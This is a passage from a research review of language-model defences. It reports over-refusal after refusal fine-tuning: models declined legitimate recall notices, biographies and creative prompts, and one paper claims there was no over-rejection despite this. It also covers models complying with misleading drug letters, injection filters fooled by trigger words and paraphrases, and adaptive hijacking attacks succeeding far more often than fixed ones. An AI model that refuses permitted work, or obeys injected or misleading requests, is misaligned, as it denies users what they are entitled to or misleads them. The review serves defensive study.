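With StruQ, Llama 3 went from 6% on the first question to 90% on the second, but this is weaker evidence of a mistaken cue than the Mistral results. The Llama prompt put the second question in a separate field marked as input, and StruQ trains a model to prioritise its instructions over anything in a data field, so ignoring a question there is close to the intended behaviour. The Mistral prompt had no such separation.

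To test the effect of trigger words, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. ProtectAI's filter flagged 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, and Lakera Guard flagged 58.5%, compared with 9.1%. The trigger words affected the fine-tuned models much less, raising their false alarm rates by at most 16 percentage points. Mistral with SecAlign raised almost no false alarms on either set.

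But the two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger words, so Li and colleagues also removed those words and ran the external filters again. ProtectAI's false alarms dropped to 23.8%, so the words caused more than half of them. Lakera Guard's dropped only to 47.7%. For some filters, then, the trigger words explain far less than the first comparison suggests.

The evidence on the effect of topic is the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues note that the defences were trained mostly on text about instructions and security, and report lower accuracy on science, general knowledge and mathematics. The largest average loss was 18.8 points, for Llama 3 with StruQ. But the study didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for the defended models also match those from the experiment with two questions in a prompt, apart from rounding. Some of the loss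 that Li and colleagues attribute to topic may therefore be due to the position effect.

For a hallucination filter, a word like "Atlantis" is the obvious equivalent of a trigger word. Question length could be another, since SECA's rewordings tend to be longer than the original questions. A filter trained on those rewordings could learn to flag long questions with elaborate vocabulary, and would do well on a test of more SECA prompts.

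### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

All of these tests used fixed sets of prompts, but attackers who adapt to a defence defeat many defences that pass such tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He et al., 2026) compared several defences for a small Qwen model and recorded the most successful attack on each. On average, these strongest attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when they were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted to the defence. The adapting attacks ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, which probably exaggerates the difference.

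*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a bigger rise, from 11% to 81%, for an agent based on a 2024 version of Claude. That test measured the model's own resistance rather than a filter's.

Fomin points out that adapting attackers and unfamiliar prompts are separate problems. A filter that handles one may fail at the other. Unfamiliar prompts are the bigger concern for most hallucinations, because ordinary users don't study the filter and revise their questions to get past it. Against someone like the customer seeking a false refund promise, however, a filter has to withstand repeated attempts to get past it, as any other repair does.

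### The case for filtering known attacks anyway

A filter that misses some new attacks can still be worth having, because attackers reuse prompts that work, and stopping those can take very little computation. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compares injection detectors ranging from a set of rules that runs in under a millisecond, to a small classifier that takes about 6 milliseconds, to a language model judge that takes seconds. A developer can run the fast checks on every prompt and save the slow ones for doubtful cases.

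*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes rule-based filters as fast and precise on known wording but easy to evade by paraphrasing. It describes classifiers as better on paraphrases but more prone to false alarms. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) argues that a simple classifier can still be a good first screen if its training data are carefully constructed so that language, length, topic and format don't reveal which prompts are attacks. Such data would remove some of the shortcuts that Akhi, Fomin and Li and colleagues found.

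Developers can also update a filter when they discover a new attack. OpenAI updated the defences of its Atlas browser after its automated testing uncovered a new class of injection, adding a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI doesn't expect this process to end, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). David C likewise advises developers to distrust products that claim to stop injection, and to limit what a system can do if an attack gets through.

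A quick update with Akhi's 24 examples was enough for the filter to catch two new types of attack, but it also made the filter reject nearly every harmless prompt in one of the same forms. Each update therefore needs harmless examples as well as attacks, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that a developer shouldn't write all of them in-house. Real user prompts would be a better source, provided someone checks that they are harmless.

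A hallucination filter's training data can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model. An injection filter can keep its training data, because old injections are still injections. But old hallucination prompts may no longer cause hallucinations, and the new model may fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. The developer would have to run the whole collection through the new model, check the answers and relabel the prompts before retraining the filter. Otherwise the filter would keep flagging questions that the new model can answer.

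## Does fine-tuning against one kind of hallucination reduce others?

Fine-tuning against one kind of hallucination can reduce others, mainly when they resemble the ones in the training data. A model that learns to reject one kind of false request often rejects the same kind on new subjects. The training is much less effective against errors in which the model follows a strong but misleading association, and it often makes models refuse questions they could have answered.

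### One drug with two names

The most favourable evidence comes from a medical study by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), *When helpfulness backfires*. They asked five models to write letters saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. One example was Tylenol and acetaminophen, which are the same drug (Mass General Brigham press release, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*).

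The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to detect the problem. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B complied for 47. Even Llama3-70B, which refused most often, did so for only 21.

The team then told the models that they could refuse and that they should first recall the facts about the drugs. With these instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. Like the warnings about planted falsehoods, the instructions helped the models use what they already knew.

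To turn this prompt into training data, the team had three GPT models answer requests with the extra instructions attached. The requests covered 50 pairs of drug names in both directions, which produced 300 examples. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B to give those answers to the same requests without the instructions. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B took less than an hour and would have cost under $10 in rented computing.

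They tested the fine-tuned models on cancer drugs that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for 100 requests.

| Model | Refused before training | Refused after training | Refused after training, with the correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 100 | 79 |
| Llama3-8B | 30 | 99 | 70 |

Chen, Gao and colleagues report similar results for performers, writers with pen names, and places, so the training transferred to new subjects and the models had not only memorised the 50 drug pairs. But every test involved two names for the same thing, so the study doesn't show whether the training would also reduce other kinds of error, such as accepting an invented film scene.

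In 21 and 29 cases, the fine-tuned models refused without giving the correct reason. They may have learned partly to distrust this type of letter instead of checking whether the names matched. To test this, the team requested 20 similar letters that made sense, based on ten real drug recalls, five imaginary event cancellations and five real government announcements. GPT-4o-mini wrote 15 of the letters and Llama3-8B wrote 12.

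One model refused 25% of the 20 legitimate requests and the other refused 40%. With so few requests, the true rates are uncertain (95% intervals of roughly 11% to 47% and 22% to 61%), but even the low ends would annoy users. The paper reports that the fine-tuned models rejected these requests more often than the originals did, yet it concludes that the training didn't cause over-rejection, partly because the models explained their refusals. The press release also says there was no over-rejection. An explanation is better than a bare refusal, but it doesn't give a pharmacist the recall notice they need.

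The models' scores hardly changed on the ten general and medical benchmarks cited in the press release. This shows that the models kept their knowledge, but most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, so a model could become much more reluctant to write letters without scoring lower.

All 300 training examples were requests that the model should refuse, which probably contributed to the problem. Including requests that it should answer might have reduced it.

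### One false detail in a picture

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, trained image-reading models on both kinds of question. They found that such models are bad at noticing one false detail in a long question. In a test where the correct answer was always "No", InternVL-3.5-14B was right about 80% of the time when the question mentioned a single object, and about 20% when it described several objects, their attributes and how they were arranged.

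A language model generated the training data by taking phrases from detailed image captions and changing one detail in each. For a picture of a cat and a door frame, the true question might ask about a cat and a door frame, and the false one about a cat and a pillar. Each question came with a correct answer and an incorrect one.

They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. For a correct answer $a^+$ and an incorrect answer $a^-$, training reduces the loss

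$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+)}{\pi_\theta(a^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the model favors the correct answer more strongly than the original did.

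Xiao and colleagues didn't check whether the models failed on each question before training them on it. *FINER* therefore tests training on a type of adversarial question, not on questions known to make the models fail.

One of their experiments comes unusually close to testing whether training against one kind of hallucination reduces others. They trained InternVL-3.5-8B on 160,000 examples of one question type at a time and tested it on all four types. Three types contain a false object, attribute or relation. The fourth is a "what" question that misdescribes something, such as asking what the dog with yellow fur is standing under when its fur is brown. A model gets credit only if it answers both the true and false versions of a question correctly, so it can't do well by always saying no.

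| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
| Objects | **78.8** | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 |
| Attributes | 71.3 | **76.7** | 56.8 | 26.5 |
| Relations | 69.2 | 73.0 | **66.7** | 24.1 |
| "What" questions | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | **46.5** |

Training on one type of question raised the score on that type by an average of about 12 points, but raised scores on the other types by only about 2, even though the types are similar. Scores rose in nine of the twelve cases where the model was trained on one type and tested on another, which supports the paper's view that the model learns something general about rejecting false details. But training on questions about relations lowered the score on questions about objects by five points.

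The full training mixture also helped on tests that other researchers built. The most informative is HaloQuest, which separates questions with a false premise, questions the image doesn't contain enough information to answer, and questions that are hard because of the image itself.

| Model | False premise | Not enough information | Visually difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.9 → 73.9 | 38.0 → 57.0 | 50.5 → 50.5 |
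| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.2 → 87.5 | 76.0 → 86.7 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 64.4 → 80.7 | 51.2 → 66.9 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 70.0 → 79.2 | 54.5 → 61.2 | 63.7 → 63.7 |

All of the improvement came from questions with something wrong or missing, and none of the four models improved on visually difficult questions. Training apparently made the models better at flagging flawed questions but not at interpreting images. If text models behave the same way, training them on false premises won't help with the reworded algebra problem, which has nothing wrong or missing.

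Gains elsewhere were smaller. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a single object is in the picture, all four models gained less than one point. LLaVA-1.6 got slightly worse on two other tests, falling from 58.0 to 57.4 on DASH and from 56.5 to 56.0 on a test of relations. Changes that small could be noise. The trade-off is clearer with RLAIF-V, a rival training method, which raised another model's HaloQuest score from 39.9 to 62.4 but lowered its DASH score from 79.0 to 76.3.

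The *FINER* models showed little sign of over-refusal. Their average scores on six general benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The table compares versions of the training on InternVL-3.5-8B, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the correct answers.

| Training | Questions about one object (RePOPE) | Questions about several objects | General ability (MMStar) |
|---|---|---|---|
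| None | 91.5 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Imitation, false questions only | 69.1 | 47.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation, true and false questions | 92.2 | 37.5 | 63.3 |
| DPO, false questions only | 93.1 | 75.8 | 68.3 |
| DPO, true and false questions | 93.1 | 76.5 | 68.3 |

Training a model to imitate answers to false questions alone did a lot of damage. Adding true questions restored the score on single objects but not the other two scores. DPO did no such damage even without true questions, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as the balance of the data. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the imitation runs used a learning rate 20 times higher, which changes a model more at each step.

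The drug-request study trained its models by imitation, using only requests that deserved refusal. The same combination did worst here on questions about one object. This may be why the drug-request models refused so many good requests, although the two studies used very different models and tasks.

### Arbitrary guesses and misleading associations

A question with a false premise contains an error that the model could notice. Many hallucinations are answers to questions with no such error, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes of these.

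An *unassociated* hallucination is a more or less arbitrary guess. For example, a model that has no information about someone called Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". An *associated* hallucination is a wrong answer based on a real connection, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name and Chicago often appear together.

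To tell the two apart, they tested how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name. A language model uses attention to carry information from earlier words to the place where it writes the next one. They blocked the attention coming from the name and compared the model's predictions with and without it. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities for the next token, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

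$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

The divergence is zero when blocking the name doesn't change the predictions, and it grows as the predictions move apart. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers.

On 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The boundary between associated and unassociated hallucinations is somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must fall below their own average, so "unassociated" means that the name had less influence, though it may still have had some.

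They then tested how well different signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
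| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The detectors were good at finding arbitrary guesses but poor at finding errors caused by misleading associations. For those errors, the probability of the answer was no better than chance as a detector. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state mostly reflects whether it is recalling something about the person, regardless of whether the result is true. This would help explain why the probes in the earlier studies missed confident errors.

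The gap for attention exists partly because the researchers used attention to sort the errors. But a person's popularity, which is measured by Wikipedia page views and doesn't involve the model, shows the same pattern.

### What refusal training does to each kind

The same team then trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse, using 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly, paired with the original answers. They tested the trained model on 200 new questions of each kind.

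The model refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

The last two figures are the same within the margin of error. Training on arbitrary guesses did not teach the model to distinguish misleading associations from correct answers. It refused a little over a quarter of both, even though half of the training examples were correct answers for it to keep.

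When the team trained the model on associated errors directly, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. Their explanation is that arbitrary guesses produce similar hidden states, so the model can learn one rule that covers many of them. Associated errors depend on the particular person, and their hidden states overlap with those of correct answers, so the model has no common pattern to learn.

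The consequences depend on what users ask about. When LLaMA was asked about roughly the least popular third of people, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were correct. For the most popular group, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. The table applies the refusal rates from the first experiment to 1,000 questions about each group. This calculation assumes the rates are the same for famous and obscure people, which the experiment didn't test.

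| | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure people, before training | 50 | 10 | 940 |
| Obscure people, after training | 35 | 7 | 169 |
| Popular people, before training | 520 | 140 | 340 |
| Popular people, after training | 367 | 101 | 61 |

This trade-off is very good for questions about obscure people, where the model loses 15 correct answers and avoids 774 false ones. For popular people, it loses 153 correct answers and avoids 318 false ones. The model makes fewer mistakes overall, but the share that are associated errors, which detectors and refusal training handle badly, rises from 29% to 62%.

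### Repairs built from invented names

Testers like to use invented names, as in the Bank of X example and the fictional blood tests, because any confident answer about them must be false. Cheang and colleagues trained on prompts about real people, so applying their results to invented names is an inference. A model has nothing stored about a name it has never seen, so most of its false statements about that name should be arbitrary guesses. Training on prompts with invented names should then reduce guessing about obscure companies, drugs and people. It shouldn't do much to reduce errors like the one about Obama and Chicago, and it may lead the model to refuse questions about real things that it knows.

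However, an invented name can still carry associations. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created 20,000 fictional people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer. They linked surnames to facts with an adjustable strength $\rho$, which ranges from 0, where a surname gives no information about the fact, to 1, where it determines the fact. Real surnames work a little like this, since many people whose names end in "-kov" come from Russia.

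They trained small models on some of these people and taught them to reply "I don't know" about others. Then they asked about people the models had never seen. As the link between surname and fact grew stronger, the models said "I don't know" less often and gave the answer the surname suggested. They also became less accurate about the people they did know. Larger models did no better, although even the largest, with a billion parameters, was small by current standards.

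A tester who invents "Bank of X" and one who invents a professor with a recognisably Russian surname may be collecting different kinds of failure. The surname gives the model a cue, and training on names like "Bank of X" might not stop the model from placing the professor in Moscow. A training set should probably include both kinds of name, and developers should report results for each separately.

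Much larger models also follow misleading associations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

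Hu and colleagues also asked models to identify a scientist from a description that fitted two similar people except for one decisive detail. The models often chose the wrong person even when they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. In both tests, the model should not learn to refuse, because each question has a right answer that it could work out. It would need to learn to give more weight to the decisive detail, and training on invented names gives it no practice at that.

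### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning can also cause hallucination. In 2024 Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it hadn't already learned made it hallucinate more. The proposed reason is that an example meant to teach the model a new fact also teaches it to answer confidently when it hasn't learned the relevant facts.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on ordinary chatbot training data. They split each training answer into claims and had another model write five questions about each claim. The model they planned to train, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. They treated a claim as known if at least two of the questions got an answer supporting it and no more than two got an answer contradicting it.

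They then built three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and only the share of known claims in the answers differed. They asked the trained models to describe 500 varied subjects and write biographies of 500 people.

| Share of factual claims the model already knew | True claims about varied subjects | True claims in biographies | Biographies refused |
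|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was clearly more accurate than the other two, which were almost equally accurate. The harm therefore doesn't seem to grow steadily with the share of unknown facts. The test covered one small model, and the answers in the three sets also differed somewhat in length.

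The training data for all three models included 302 examples of refusal, but one model later refused to write 214 biographies and another refused 4. This is probably because the set with only known claims follows a consistent rule, which is to answer when the facts are known and refuse when they aren't. Answers full of unknown facts contradict that rule, so the model learns to answer in both cases.

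For adversarial fine-tuning, this suggests that the right target answer for a failed prompt depends on whether the model has already learned the relevant facts. In the drug-request study, the models had already learned that the two names meant the same drug, so fine-tuning only had to train them to use that fact. Rewordings of questions that a model normally answers correctly should be equally safe to train on. But if the failed prompt is about an obscure court case, training on the correct details could teach the model to make up details about other obscure cases, so a refusal would be the better target.

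The Bank of X example is a borderline case. Its target response is that the bank is fictional, which the model cannot infer from the name alone. "I don't have any information about this bank" would be a safer target because it is true whether or not the bank exists.

### How the benefit spreads, and what it costs

Becker and colleagues also built a practical version of this method, which removes unknown claims from the training answers or replaces the whole answer with a refusal. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on three kinds of unanswerable question, none of which it targeted. The test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the rate of wrongful refusals can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

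| Type of unanswerable question | Correctly refused, ordinary training | Correctly refused, known claims only | Wrongly refused, ordinary training | Wrongly refused, known claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Ordinary question with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Correct refusals rose by 22 and 28 percentage points on the two types with invented words, but by only 7 on false premises. Wrongful refusals roughly doubled on all three types. On false premises, this increase outweighed the gain in correct refusals, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. The weaker result on false premises fits the distinction between arbitrary guesses and misleading associations, because the false premises in this test wrongly connect things instead of introducing unfamiliar words.

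The biographies show the same tradeoff on a larger scale. The new method reduced false claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also reduced true claims from 5,061 to 2,561. The model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary training. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, which didn't depend on facts.

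Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make over-refusal worse. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), training a model to refuse harmful requests before training it to refuse questions beyond its knowledge substantially reduced its general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order preserved both.

This matters for repairs based on adversarial testing because testers usually work on a finished model that has already had safety training. A refusal-based repair for hallucination would therefore come last, which is the order that caused the damage in the experiment. The experiment used only one method for each kind of refusal, and others may combine better, but a developer should at least repeat the general tests after adding such a repair.

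### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) offers a different explanation, that common methods of training and testing models reward guessing and penalise admitting uncertainty. A student should answer every question on an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers, and a model that developers select for high exam scores will learn to do the same.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so it beats abstaining when

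$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If wrong answers aren't penalized, the model should always guess, even when it has a 1% chance of being right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 3 points, only when it is more than 75% sure.

The choice of $c$ can change which model scores higher. On OpenAI's factual questions, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave far more wrong ones. Per 100 questions, o4-mini scores 2 points higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each wrong answer loses 1 point, it scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

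If unfamiliar facts in the training data are the main problem, a developer doing adversarial fine-tuning can avoid it by checking what the model knows before writing each target answer. If the main problem is scoring that rewards guessing, careful examples may not be enough, because training on a few hundred refusals could lose its effect as soon as the next round of training rewards guessing or the developer picks the candidate model that guesses more.

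Under the scoring account, the definition of a successful attack also matters. Sharma and colleagues counted an abstention as a failure, which made sense because the document contained the answer. If a developer applied the same rule to questions without a document and trained the model to lower the attack success rate, the model would learn to guess. One of the factuality scores that Becker and colleagues used instead treats a refusal as fully accurate, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Their method scored 76.4 on biographies by this measure, although only 56.2% of the claims it made were true.

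Both accounts could be right, since training a model on answers full of unfamiliar facts also rewards it for guessing. The controlled test with known and unknown claims is good evidence for the effect of unfamiliar facts, because little else changed. The later training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from several training stages, suggests that incentives matter too. After imitation training, 30.7% of its claims in biographies were true, and it refused to write 9 of the 500. After two further stages that rewarded preferred or verifiably correct answers, 51.8% were true and it refused 229. Those stages changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of scoring, but they show that later training can greatly change how willing a model is to answer. A fix made at one stage therefore needs to be tested again after the next.

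## Are prompts that fooled a model better training data than ordinary ones?

Prompts that fooled a model are usually better than ordinary ones for training it to resist similar prompts, but for improving its answers to other questions they are often no better and sometimes worse. Comparing a model before and after training can't show whether they are better than ordinary prompts. If a model makes fewer mistakes after training on 10,000 questions that fooled it, 10,000 ordinary questions might have helped just as much, without the work of searching for ones that fool it.

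A fair test trains one copy of a model on adversarial questions and another on the same number of ordinary questions, then tests both on questions from other sources. The most careful such test, from 2021, used models that copy their answers from a supplied passage. These models can pick the wrong words but can't make any up, so the results are indirect evidence about hallucination.

### A randomised trial of question writing

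In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues had 741 online workers write questions about the openings of Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned each worker to fool the language model BERT, to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model involved. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions about a passage. Workers trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it answered wrongly.

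Because the question writers were assigned to tasks at random and the passages came from the same pool, any consistent difference between the questions should come from the attempt to fool a model.

The team used questions from the BERT experiment to build three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded. The third contained ordinary questions. All three sets had the same number of questions about any given passage. The team trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on each set, ten times per combination, then repeated the process with questions from the ELECTRA experiment.

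The table gives the share of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right, as a simple average across the datasets in each column. The adversarial tests are three sets from an earlier study, in which people wrote questions to fool other models. The 12 other datasets range from biomedicine to news and trivia. The "original data" are 23,100 existing questions, which the team had also used to train the versions of BERT and ELECTRA that the workers tried to fool.

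| RoBERTa's training data | Adversarial tests | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample from the same workers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original data only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original data + questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original data + random sample | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original data + ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

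Training on questions that had fooled BERT beat training on ordinary ones by 6 to 10 points on each adversarial test. It did worse on 11 of the 12 other datasets, by about 6 points on average across all 12. The exception was DROP, which is also adversarial because its creators accepted only questions that existing models got wrong.

The lower half of the table is closer to how a developer would repair a model, which would normally be by adding new examples to existing data. Adding questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's average on the adversarial tests from 26.7 to 36.9 but lowered its average on the other datasets from 46.6 to 42.2. Adding the same number of ordinary questions raised the average on those other datasets to 47.7.

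RoBERTa was also trained on another model's failures, whereas developers usually want to train a model on its own failures. The results for that were weaker. After training only on questions that had fooled it, BERT averaged 16.9 on the adversarial tests and 23.4 on the other datasets, compared with 17.7 and 33.2 after training on ordinary questions. BERT's scores varied a lot between runs, and when the original data was added, training on its own failures did put it about 3.5 points ahead on the adversarial tests. ELECTRA did no better on those tests when trained on questions from workers who had tried to fool it than when trained on ordinary ones.

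### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Models trained on the random sample did about as well on the adversarial tests as models trained on the successful attacks, and almost 5 points better on the other datasets. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Developers usually keep only the prompts that worked, so they may be throwing away the more useful part of the collection.

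One likely reason is that the questions that fooled BERT cover a narrower range. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample and 50 among those that had fooled BERT. For "who", the counts were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so workers had little reason to ask about them. Training only on the questions that fooled it therefore gives a model few examples of common, easy questions.

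Mistakes in the answer key may also have contributed. If a worker marked the wrong answer and BERT found the right one, the software recorded a successful attack. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the team discarded all the work of anyone who made too many errors, but some wrong answers must have remained. They would tend to be more common in the set that fooled BERT, just as a judge's false alarms are more common among the successes of a long search.

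When a model answers from memory, the prompts that fool it will also usually involve more unfamiliar facts than ordinary prompts do, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can cause hallucination. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93%, then fell about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

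The damage depended on how much the new names resembled real ones. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece didn't have this effect, and even a million new facts about code-like names caused almost no forgetting. Fine-tuning on prompts with invented names may therefore cause this damage, since testers usually choose realistic names.

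Kaplan and colleagues also limited the damage with self-distillation, which penalises the model during training for moving too far from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the damage from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. A simpler option, from *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is to add a few examples the model already knows towards the end of training.

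### Twenty rounds of attacks

The workers who attacked BERT and ELECTRA faced models that never changed. A developer can instead retrain the model after each batch of attacks and ask people to fool the new version. Wallace, Williams and colleagues did this for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021).

Their workers read a passage and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't, and the model had to tell which. For a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday, one worker fooled the model with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which does follow from the passage. One group tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third wrote statements without a model. Each group produced 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels.

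The team tested the resulting models on about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, ordinary statements were the best training data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was the most accurate, at 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. That model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate.

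Updating the model probably helped because workers couldn't keep using the same trick. Their statements became longer and more complex over the rounds, and had a wider vocabulary than ordinary statements. They also contained fewer clues to the label. A classifier given the statement without the passage predicted the label correctly 75.4% of the time for ordinary statements and 69.7% for those written against the updated model.

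These results look better for adversarial data than the randomised trial's, but the two studies differ in more than the number of rounds. Wallace and colleagues used the same ten passages for training and testing, so their model was trained on about 700 statements per passage, compared with about three questions per passage in the randomised trial. The 20-round study shows that persistent attacks can cover a small subject thoroughly. That might help a company whose chatbot answers questions about one refund policy, but a general assistant covers too many subjects for this.

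The advantage also didn't extend to other material. On two standard datasets for the same task, all three trained models were about as accurate as the model had been before the 20 rounds. With a newer model, ALBERT, the lead over ordinary data on the original ten passages shrank to 2.7 points (85.8% versus 83.1%).

Adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect as ordinary ones. Accuracy from training on ordinary statements had levelled off well before round 20, so spending the difference on more ordinary statements probably wouldn't have closed the gap. A developer who can pay for only a few rounds should probably collect ordinary statements.

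### A limit on how far a fix carries

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a standard result about systems that learn from one kind of data and then work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to sort the mail of a new one. If $h$ is the trained classifier, $S$ the source of its training data and $T$ the data it will face, then

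$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the classifier's error rate on the new data, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on data like its training set. The middle term measures how differently the two kinds of data can separate one classifier from another:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'}\bigl|\Pr_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr_T[h \ne h']\bigr|.$$

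The difference is large if two classifiers of the same type can agree on nearly all the training data and still disagree often on the new data. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of errors on $S$ and $T$ that a single classifier of this type can achieve. Another term covers sampling error when people estimate the difference from a limited number of examples.

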